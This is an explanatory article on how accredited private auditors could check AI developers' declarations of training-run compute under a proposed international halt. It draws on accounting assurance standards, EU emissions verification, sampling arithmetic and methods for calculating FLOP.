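# Independent Auditors for AI Training Run Declarations

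## Training run declarations and the case for outside auditors

A training run declaration is a formal statement in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tells an authority how much computing one training run used, on which machines, between which dates and with what data. Such declarations would matter most under an international halt on training the most capable ("frontier") models, if the halt exempted specified runs. Someone would then have to check that the exempted runs were what their developers claimed. An accredited private auditor could do this. The auditor would be a firm independent of the developer that examines the declaration and signs an opinion on it, as accountants do for company accounts. This is a proposal, and no such halt is known to be in force.

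### Training runs and the FLOP count

A current AI model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers pass examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce them, repeating this for weeks or months. A training run is one such process from beginning to end. Treaty drafters prefer a wider definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, is one of the fullest drafts of a halt with exemptions. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, so the term covers later fine-tuning of a finished model as well as the long first phase, called pre-training.

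Developers and regulators usually express the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. The total depends on both the speed of the chips and how long they run. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the common 16-bit number format. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. Because developers can also train in other number formats, the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher.

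A halt uses FLOP as a stand-in for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training, so they limit computation instead. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists several practical advantages of this approach: frontier models need enormous amounts of computing, the chips are physical objects that outsiders can detect and count, and only a few companies make or own enough of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) caution that even if outsiders could prove that a run stayed under a given number of operations, somebody would still have to show that the limit addresses the danger, which an auditor's opinion on the count could not do.

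### Why exemptions call for declarations

If every AI chip had to be shut down, inspectors at a known data centre would only need to confirm that the power was off. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that those chips may be creating large economic value or supporting critical services. Proposals for a halt therefore let chips keep running existing models (inference), and some also allow training. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. An international technical body could still authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China.

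A newer design would work through the hardware. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed to stop making chips that can train frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and to make chips fit only for inference instead. Two of them explain the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Even this "hardwired pause" has exemptions, since members of the group suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*.

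Once some training is lawful, watching the machines from outside reveals little about whether a particular run is allowed. Twenty thousand chips drawing full power for three months look much the same whether or not the run has permission, and whether it stops at the permitted size or continues to twice that. Mint observes that anyone who wanted to train far beyond today's models in secret would have to disguise the use of hundreds of thousands of chips as something innocent, such as inference. Exemptions would also let them disguise it as permitted training. A declaration makes that harder, because the developer commits to specific figures that someone else can compare with the machines, the records and the data.

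### The position at the end of 2026

Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. A year later, little has changed in the two countries that would have to lead it. The American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reports, and President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to begin talks, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the aims the US Treasury secretary gave for the talks were to avoid misunderstandings, share practices for testing models, keep human judgement in control and open a channel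 for reporting serious incidents; they did not include limits on training.

Leading developers want rules, but not a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that AI development should slow down but calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, proposes shared safety standards but presents building smarter AI as imperative. Amodei's proposals are still relevant to audited declarations. According to a Japanese summary by Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), they include compulsory testing and audits by government agencies or government-licensed third parties, and a power for the authorities to block training that poses unacceptable risks. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a route that would bypass Washington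 and Beijing, in which countries such as India, Japan and Brazil would make independent audits a condition of access to their markets. PYMNTS summarises their commentary in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). Either scheme would raise the question of what a private auditor can credibly attest to, with or without a halt.

### What a declaration would contain

The closest thing to a template is the report that Scher and colleagues would require before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. It would contain all the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would have to report each one it made. A separate register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every sizeable cluster, and the connections between them.

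A declaration made before a training run can only contain estimates, because runs crash and resume, and developers lengthen them or change the data. A declaration fit for audit would need a second part, filed after the run, that gives the actual dates, machines, data, FLOP count and number format, and lists every departure from the plan. It would also have to identify the finished model, since an auditor might otherwise confirm records that belong to a different one.

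The table shows an invented declaration, with round numbers to make later calculations easy to follow.

| Item | Declared figure (invented) | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 500 billion parameters, dense | "Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens | A token is a word or a fragment of one |
| Hardware | 20,000 H100 chips | All of them work on the same run |
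| Duration | 90 days | The time from first to last step |
| Training steps | 1.25 million | One step is one adjustment of the parameters, here after 16 million tokens |
| Total compute | 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP | About six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb |

The run is sixty times the limit above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and twenty times their figure for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Under their draft, the run would need a special authorisation to go ahead.

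### Three claims in one document

A developer that signs such a declaration makes three claims, and an auditor may be able to support one of them but do little to support another.

The claim of occurrence is that the developer used the declared code, data and machines to produce the declared model. It would be false if the developer had handed over the records of a harmless run and used the 20,000 chips to train something else.

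Accuracy means that the declared figures are correct, which they may not be even if the run is genuine. If the developer had used 30 trillion tokens, the true total would be about 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 50% more than the developer told the permitting authority. Such an error can come from fraud or a careless count.

Completeness is the claim that the developer declared everything it should have. A declaration could be incomplete even if every number in the table is correct, because the developer may have left out a second run in another building or a long phase of further training after the ninetieth day.

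Baker and colleagues divide the work of verification similarly. They treat occurrence and accuracy as one task, confirming that declared uses of computing are what the developer reported. They split completeness into two tasks, accounting for all use of the data centres that the verifiers know about and making sure that no large hidden ones exist. The split matters for a private auditor because a developer can open its own data centres and records to an accounting firm but cannot vouch for anyone else's. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the state declares the large clusters on its territory, and a firm hired to examine one company's run has no obvious way to search a country for others.

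### Who declares, who attests and who relies on the result

Four parties have a stake in the declaration. The developer writes it. The permitting authority, national or international, receives it and grants the exemption. The auditor examines it and signs an opinion. The other states in the agreement hold back their own training on the understanding that everyone else does too. These states carry much of the risk because, as Baker and colleagues note, one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. They are also the least able to see what happens inside a foreign data centre.

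An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on someone else's statement. In self-certification, only the developer signs. Mynavi News reported Anthropic's announcement that it had moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027. This is a company's statement about its own training. It may well be true, but another country would hardly stake its security on such statements, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting does not remove the need for external oversight.

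Government inspectors would have more power than auditors. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, on-site American and Chinese inspectors must approve a run in writing before it starts, and either side may refuse. An auditor could only report its findings and leave the decision to the authority.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is also different from auditing a declaration. A tester examines what the finished model can do, for example whether it would help someone build a biological weapon, while an auditor checks how the model was made. The accuracy of a declaration therefore doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. Auditing can still support testing. Baker and colleagues observe that much of verification consists of identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that others can run their tests on the right ones.

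### Private firms or state inspectors

Proposals for international agreements have mostly assigned verification to states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Seven include on-site inspectors, and five include a way to audit declared runs, either through cryptographic proof or by rerunning part of the work. The comparison has no category for accredited private auditors.

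The argument for outside auditors comes from work on AI companies in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information cannot be enough, because much of what an outsider would need to see is legitimately confidential and takes an expert to interpret. Companies in other industries have a poor record of checking themselves, and governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and agility to do all the checking. The paper proposes private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, with deep but secure access to internal information, including how a company allocates its computing power. Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems.

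For training runs, confidentiality is probably the most persuasive of these grounds. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their draft agreement, which would put inspectors from rival powers inside the training facility, risks leaking sensitive information. A developer might show a contractually bound audit firm material that it would fight to keep from a foreign official, and the firm could report its conclusion without sharing the underlying code or data. Speed is also a consideration, because a 90-day run leaves a public body little time to recruit a team.

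The argument from expertise is weaker than it looks, because private firms also struggle to find people who understand training at this scale. Brundage and colleagues list growing the auditing profession without losing quality among their most urgent problems. They rate the confidence an audit gives on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, and they judge the top two to be out of reach for now. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in the argument, though that does not make it wrong.

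The UN Scientific Advisory Board offers a different kind of precedent: private firms already carry out checks on behalf of states, as when airlines check passenger lists and banks check identities. The parallel is loose because an auditor's client would be paying for the check itself and would have a strong interest in the result, while an airline passenger pays for a flight and the check comes with it.

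The main doubt is whether a private firm should vouch for its client in a matter of international security. Brundage and colleagues have in mind users, investors, insurers and policymakers, who mostly need protection against a company that cuts corners. States that rely on a training run declaration must also guard against a government that wants its own developer to cheat. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for methods that work even against states determined to conceal a violation. A firm with its offices, staff and licence in the developer's country would struggle to meet that standard, because the government it might have to expose can put pressure on it. If the firm is from elsewhere, the developer's government may not let it in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that verification built into the chips is particularly attractive where the parties cannot easily find an auditor they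 all trust.

A mixed arrangement could reduce the problem. Private auditors would examine each declaration for the permitting authority, and other states would keep the right to send inspectors to repeat any part of the work. The auditors would then know that someone might catch a false opinion. But inspectors would need to see the developer's material to repeat the work, so each inspection would cause the developer to lose some of the confidentiality that made a private auditor attractive.

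## How auditors of accounts and emissions reach an opinion

Accountants often sign opinions on statements that have little to do with money, such as a factory's emissions or a data centre's security. In most countries, they follow standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) when they do. One of these, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), covers attestation on anything other than past financial figures, so an accountant checking a training run declaration today would probably work under it. A specialist who is not an accountant could also use it if the specialist's firm accepted ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

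Greenhouse gas statements have had their own standard, ISAE 3410. The IAASB (2025) is replacing it with a broader standard on sustainability reporting, ISSA 5000, for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Accountants will also stop using ISAE 3000 for sustainability information then, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025). A training run declaration is not sustainability information, so ISAE 3000 would remain the default until somebody wrote a dedicated standard.

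### From criteria to opinion

An engagement starts from criteria, the benchmarks for measuring what is being reported. For company accounts, these are the accounting rules, which determine, for example, the year in which a sale counts as revenue. A developer would apply the criteria to its training run and write the result in the declaration, and the auditor would judge whether that result contains a material misstatement. Without suitable criteria, the auditor has nothing to compare the declaration with and should normally turn the job down.

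The auditor and the client also agree how strong the opinion will be. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states positively that the declaration is free from material misstatement. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that nothing has come to light to suggest a material misstatement. The IAASB asks that even this weaker opinion raise the reader's confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", which is a low standard for a state relying on the opinion for its security.

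Next the auditor works out where the declaration is most likely to be wrong. In the invented run of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, the auditor can confirm the number of chips fairly easily by counting them. The number of tokens comes from the developer's own software, and a developer that wanted to exceed its permit would have a reason to understate it, so an auditor would spend more time checking that number. The auditor also sets a materiality level, the size of error that would rule out a clean opinion. In company accounts, a common starting point is 5% of profit before tax.

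The auditor then tests the developer's controls and figures. A control is a procedure by which the developer prevents or catches its own mistakes, such as a rule that no job starts on the cluster without an entry in a central log. To test this rule, the auditor picks some jobs and looks for their entries. If the control works, the auditor can rely more on the log and check fewer individual figures. Tests of detail check the figures themselves. The auditor might multiply 1.25 million steps by 16 million tokens per step, confirm that this makes 20 trillion tokens, and trace a selection of steps back to the machines' records. Analytical procedures compare a figure with what the auditor would expect. If the chips drew full power for 110 days and the developer declared 90, the developer has to explain the other 20.

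Near the end of the audit, the developer's management signs a letter accepting responsibility for the declaration and confirming that it has given the auditor all relevant information. In these written representations, named managers vouch for claims that are hard to test, such as the claim that no other run took place. Because the representations are still the client's word, auditors use them to support other evidence, not to replace it.

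The auditor can reach one of four opinions.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The statement is free from material misstatement | Every declared figure agrees with the evidence, within the agreed tolerance |
| Qualified | The statement is correct except for one limited matter, which the auditor describes | The records for four of the 90 days are corrupt, and everything else agrees |
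| Adverse | Material errors affect the statement as a whole | The developer declared 20 trillion tokens and used 30 trillion |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence for any opinion | The developer kept no usable logs |

ISAE 3000 also lets the auditor withdraw from the engagement, where the law permits, when a qualified opinion would not be enough to warn the reader. Withdrawal would be a poor outcome for a halt because the permitting authority would learn that the auditor had left but not necessarily why, and the developer could look for another auditor. The authority could require any auditor who withdraws to report the reasons to it.

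### The arithmetic of audit risk

Auditors cannot check everything, so they plan for a small chance of being wrong. ISA 200, the IAASB's standard on the general aims of a company audit, defines audit risk as the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. Textbooks break it into three factors:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if the developer had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to catch the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. An auditor can only assess inherent and control risk, but can reduce detection risk by doing more work.

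Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. The auditor assumes that the declaration would certainly be wrong without controls (inherent risk 1) and that the controls catch half of all material errors (control risk 0.5). The highest acceptable detection risk is then 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5) = 0.10, so the auditor's tests may miss at most one material error in ten. These inputs are judgements, and the formula makes them look more exact than they are.

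For a training run, the control risk of 0.5 is the most doubtful input. The developer operates the controls, and managers who want to hide something can order staff to bypass them. ISA 240, the IAASB's standard on fraud in company accounts, requires auditors to treat such an override as a significant risk at every company. An auditor guarding against deliberate deception would have to set control risk at 1, which would halve the acceptable detection risk to 5%.

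The detection risk determines how many items the auditor needs to check. If a share *p* of all items is wrong and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains no wrong items is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence of finding at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which takes a sample of 59 if 5% of the items are wrong and 149 if 2% are. If the auditor trusted the developer's controls and accepted a detection risk of 10%, samples of 45 and 114 would be enough. Not trusting the controls therefore adds only 14 checks in the first case and 35 in the second.

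The total number of items hardly affects how many an auditor needs to check. If 59 random steps out of 1.25 million are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the steps are wrong, just as if there were only 5,000 steps. But a developer that had falsified one step in a thousand, or 1,250 in all, would have a 94% chance of escaping detection with a sample of 59. The auditor would need to check about 3,000 steps to reduce that chance to 5%.

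The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a wrong item, which a good forgery may prevent. A more basic limit is that the sample comes from the developer's own list of steps and runs, so a sample of any size will miss a run that the developer left off.

### A year in the EU Emissions Trading System

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories and airlines must give up one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Since allowances cost money, operators have a reason to under-report, much as an AI developer would have a reason to declare less computing than it used. An outside verifier therefore checks every annual report. The rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which is still in force and was last consolidated in June 2025.

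Before the emissions begin, the operator writes a monitoring plan saying what it will measure and how, and submits it to the national authority for approval. The verifier then uses the approved plan as its criteria for that site. If the operator significantly changes the plan during the year without approval, the verifier must tell the operator to get approval, and must mention the change in the final report if approval does not arrive in time.

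After the year ends, the operator draws up its emission report and gives it to an accredited verifier, which must be independent of both the operator and the authority. Before taking the job, the verifier must estimate how long the work will take and make sure it has people with the right skills. The contract must let it charge for extra time if the site proves more complicated than expected or the data contain errors. This is sensible because a verifier on a fixed fee would lose money by following up a suspicion.

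The verifier studies the site, assesses the risks and plans which controls to test and which data to sample. It follows the figures from the original measurements through the operator's computer systems to the report, recalculates them and compares them with outside sources. For an airline, this includes checking the list of flights against air traffic data from Eurocontrol (the European air traffic organisation) or a similar body, so the airline cannot hide a flight just by leaving it out of its own records. The verifier also compares the fuel the airline says it burned with the fuel it bought.

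The verifier must normally visit the site to inspect the measuring devices, interview staff and check that the report covers every source of emissions within the site's boundaries. With the authority's approval, it may skip the visit at some simple or remote sites if it can access all the data from elsewhere. One example is a small or medium-sized plant that burns only natural gas and measures it with a legally controlled billing meter. But the verifier must always visit if it is checking a site's emission report for the first time or has not visited during the two previous reporting periods.

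When the verifier finds errors, it tells the operator, who must correct them. If an error is in a sample, the verifier asks what caused it and decides whether to enlarge the sample. A colleague who took no part in the work then reviews the whole file and judges whether the evidence supports the opinion.

A verifier may call an emission report satisfactory only if it is free from material misstatement. Otherwise the verifier has to state that material errors remain, that the evidence was too limited, or that departures from the monitoring plan leave too much unclear. Unlike an accountant, the verifier cannot give a qualified opinion, and this suits an authority that has to accept or reject a figure.

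The operator sends both reports to the authority, normally by the end of March, and surrenders allowances for the verified total by the end of September. If the report fails verification, the authority estimates the emissions itself and errs on the high side. A permitting authority for training runs could borrow this rule. If a developer failed to get a satisfactory opinion, the authority could assume that all the developer's chips had run at full speed for the whole period, which would give the developer a strong reason to keep good records.

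### How large an error matters

The regulation sets the materiality level for emission reports at 5% of total reported emissions for installations that emit up to 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and 2% for larger ones. The same dividing line applies to airlines. In June 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) left these levels unchanged and added a 5% level for two new kinds of report, one on the climate effects of flying that don't come from carbon dioxide and one on companies' progress towards climate neutrality.

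Percentages like these would be far too loose for a halt. Two per cent of the invented run is 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. An auditor who applied the stricter of the two emissions levels could therefore give a clean opinion on a declaration that left enough computing unexplained for a forbidden run. Emissions trading can tolerate the error because a missing tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from and small errors in many reports partly cancel out, but under a halt the damage could come from a single hidden run.

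The level would therefore have to be an absolute amount of computing, and the lower it was, the more steps the auditor would have to check. Suppose that the developer had diverted some of the 1.25 million steps to another model and forged their records, and that checking a forged step would always expose it. To be 95% sure of catching a diversion of 10^24 FLOP, the auditor would need to check 179 random steps. For a diversion of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which Scher and colleagues would start to require approval, the number rises to about 18,000. Checking 179 steps looks practicable, but whether checking 18,000 does depends on how much work each check takes.

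The European Commission also lets verifiers use judgement. A misstatement is material if it could change how the authority treats the report, and a verifier may treat a small error as material because of its nature or circumstances. A treaty would need this judgement even more. If a developer declared 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.01 × 10^24, the error would be only 2%, but it would conceal a breach of the ban.

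### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of a developer's safety and security as a whole. The table gives their view as of January 2026. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Access and duration | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed training runs; any intentional concealment | Now |
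| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least; samples of training logs and data, records of how the company allocates its computing, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, training data and detailed compute accounts, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs, if the compute accounting is good enough | Tampering with the monitoring equipment or the chip supply; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
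| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Running twenty thousand chips for 90 days uses 43 million chip-hours. Assuming a chip-hour costs two dollars, the run would cost about $86 million, and an audit costing several million dollars would add a few per cent. The technology and staff are harder to obtain than the money, and the dates in the table depend on investment that had not yet been made when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

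Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "treaty-grade" for AAL-4, and give verification of an agreement between the United States and China as a possible use. They took the idea of very high assurance from arms control because they found no settled definition of it in the auditing literature. Accountants normally offer at most reasonable assurance, a weaker standard that the European Commission defines for emissions as "a high but not absolute level of assurance".

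However, the claims in a declaration may not all need the same level of assurance. An AAL-2 auditor with samples of the logs and the company's compute allocation records could probably catch a careless token count. That would support the declaration's accuracy, as long as the developer was honest. Because an auditor at this level assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, the opinion would provide much less assurance that the records belong to the declared run.

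Auditors need at least AAL-3 to confirm that a developer has declared every run, since AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits cannot detect undisclosed ones. One sample conclusion for AAL-3 is that compute accounting confirms there were no undisclosed runs above an agreed threshold, which is close to what a permitting authority would want. But this conclusion assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A government helping its developer cheat could undermine both assumptions. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 where the stakes are very high, and rival states under a halt are such parties. A treaty that required AAL-4 for every exempted run could not exempt any until the methods for it existed. If the treaty accepted AAL-3 instead, it would need something other than the auditor's opinion to deal with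 cheating by states.

The narrower scope of a declaration helps only a little. A declaration covers one training run, not all of a developer's safety practices, so an auditor could leave out much of what an AAL-3 audit covers. But to show that the declaration is complete, the auditor has to account for every chip the company controls. The auditor would also need to be in place before the run starts, because it can't continuously monitor a 90-day run that has already finished.

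### What carries over to training runs

The most useful part of the emissions system is the approved monitoring plan. A permitting authority could approve a measurement plan with each exemption, and the auditor would then check whether the developer had followed it. This would settle many arguments about method before the developer had any figures to defend. AI audits could also use the emissions system's independent review of the file and its clear choice between a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory report, with almost no changes.

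No authority has yet set criteria for the measurements in the plan. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. This can add about a third to the operations the chips perform without changing the finished model. The invented run would then come to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP by the rule of thumb and about 8.0 × 10^25 by a count of all operations performed. Without a rule on which count to use, an auditor could not call either figure a misstatement. The higher figure would apply under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but the draft does not have the force of law. Similar questions arise over steps that a developer repeats after a crash and computing that it uses to generate training data.

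Emissions rules also specify how imprecise a measurement may be. The European Commission excludes this permitted uncertainty from its definition of a misstatement, so an operator whose meter is off by an amount within the limits has not made a misstatement. Training runs would need a similar allowance for gaps in the logs and faulty counters. A new authority would not have to set every limit correctly at the start. The EU's verification rules for its carbon border levy, *Regulation 2025/2546* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), let the Commission revise materiality levels as it gains practical experience.

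Another gap is the lack of outside records. An emissions verifier can use air traffic data and fuel invoices, which come from organisations that gain nothing if the operator under-reports. Nobody keeps comparable outside records of training runs, and most of the evidence about a run comes from the developer's own systems. Electricity suppliers and chip sellers hold some independent records, but these show how much computing was possible, not what the developer did with it.

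The treatment of fraud is the hardest thing to adapt. The IAASB's definition of a misstatement covers both intentional and unintentional ones, including omissions. But ISA 240 says auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, because people who commit fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the records or agree on a false story. Random sampling works well for finding mistakes that nobody is trying to hide, but much less well when a developer can choose where to cheat and prepare the supporting records.

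Letting clients correct errors could help a developer that is cheating. An emissions verifier who finds a discrepancy tells the operator and asks for an explanation, which is reasonable when the likely cause is a broken meter. But a developer hiding a training run would learn from the same question what the auditor could see, and could alter its records to fit. Auditors of training runs would therefore need to return ordinary mistakes to the developer for correction, but report signs of deception directly to the permitting authority without warning the developer.

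To tell an honest mistake from a deliberate misstatement, the auditor would need signs that the treaty or the authority had defined in advance. One sign is the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes tend to fall on both sides of the true figure, while a developer trying to stay under a limit will make errors that lower the total. Another sign would be records that someone changed after the run. A deliberate misstatement should count whatever its size, because a developer that forges the records of even ten training steps has shown that the auditor cannot rely on the rest.

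## Checking the declared amount of compute

Developers calculate the total compute of a training run rather than measuring it directly. They work it out either from the size of the model and its data or from the chips used and how long they ran. An auditor can do both calculations and check whether they agree. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines help developers determine whether a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risks under the EU's AI Act.

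### Two ways to calculate the total

The first calculation starts with a single token. In a forward pass, the model processes the token, which takes about two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the usual formula from this:

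training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For the invented run, 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion makes 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more compute as texts get longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. They consider the 6% difference small, which it is for most purposes, but an auditor with a materiality level of 5% would have to object to it, although both figures are good-faith counts of the same run.

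The second calculation uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations. In the invented run, 20,000 H100s work for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At their peak of 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s), they could perform 1.54 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 6.15 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 2.5% more than the figure from the model.

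### Why the auditor must measure utilisation

The close match depends on the assumed 40% utilisation. This is a reasonable guess, since *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 on the same type of chip. At 35%, the hardware figure falls to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 45% it rises to 6.9 × 10^25, both outside the 5.7 to 6.3 × 10^25 that a 5% materiality level would allow. Each percentage point of utilisation changes the figure by 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for a whole forbidden run.

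Typical industry figures for utilisation don't narrow this down enough. Erben and colleagues put the normal range for language models at 20% to 60%. If the developer had declared 20 trillion tokens but used 30 trillion, its chips would have needed to run at 58.5% utilisation. An auditor might find that suspiciously high but could not rule it out.

The auditor could ask the developer for its own measurement, usually model FLOP utilisation (MFU), but this would not be independent evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines MFU as the tokens processed per second multiplied by six times the number of parameters, divided by the chips' peak speed. A developer that understates its tokens will therefore understate its MFU by the same proportion, so the two totals will still agree.

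A better test is to time the work. The invented run fits 1.25 million steps into 90 days, so each step takes 6.2 seconds on average. The auditor could run the declared code on the same machines for an hour and time the steps. If they take about 6.2 seconds, the declared work fills the 90 days. If they take 4.1 seconds, the declared work fills only two-thirds of the 90 days. The chips had time for 30 trillion tokens, and the developer has to explain what the chips did for the remaining third. A dishonest developer could hand over slower code than it had used, so the auditor should use a copy of the code that the developer deposited before the run.

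### A real run with both sets of figures

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to do both calculations. Reflection AI did in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the pre-training of a model whose parameters anyone can download. The table compares that pre-training run with the invented run.

| Item | Invented run | Beam, pre-training only |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 500 billion | 23.4 billion |
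| Tokens | 20 trillion | 23.8 trillion |
| **Total from the model** | **6.0 × 10^25 FLOP** | **3.3 × 10^24 FLOP** |
| Chips | 20,000 H100 | 6,144 GB300 |
| Duration | 90 days | 21.9 days |
| Peak speed per chip | 989 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s |
| Utilisation while training | 40%, assumed for the whole period | 18% |
| Share of time spent on useful steps | Included above | 77% |
| **Total from the hardware** | **6.15 × 10^25 FLOP** | **3.6 × 10^24 FLOP** |

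Beam's hardware total is 8.5% above the total from the model. Rounding in the published 18% could explain about three percentage points of the gap, and an auditor would have to ask about the rest. The check is also less independent than it looks, because Reflection calculated its MFU from the token count, as described above.

The 77% is the run's goodput, the share of time spent on training steps kept in the finished model. Reflection had to restart the run 103 times, and each time the chips took about an hour to get back near full speed. An auditor who ignored the interruptions and used the 21% that Reflection reports for steady running would get 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 64% more than the model figure.

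For 1.7 of the 21.9 days, Reflection used the cluster for other purposes. This may have been ordinary work, but at the steady 21%, the chips could have performed 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, over forty times the size at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a run. In a training run declaration, the developer would have to state what the machines were doing during such gaps.

### What belongs in the total

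Two auditors with perfect records could still reach very different totals if nobody had told them which work to count. The European Commission tells developers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, then lists exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues for a wider count because developers will move work into any category the rules exclude.

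Their first principle is to count everything the developer spends on developing the model. They would exempt open resources that others provide free, and work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates but would have to justify them, along with any exemptions, in an itemised report that an auditor can check. The last two principles are to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and to update the rules regularly.

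| Work | EU guidelines | Casper's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Steps repeated after a crash | Not mentioned | Count |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Leave out | Count if part of the project |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including rejected samples | Count |
| Synthetic data that the developer has published | Leave out | Regulators may count it if recent |
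| Training a larger model to teach this one | Leave out | Count |
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risks |
| Testing for national security risks | Leave out | Leave out |

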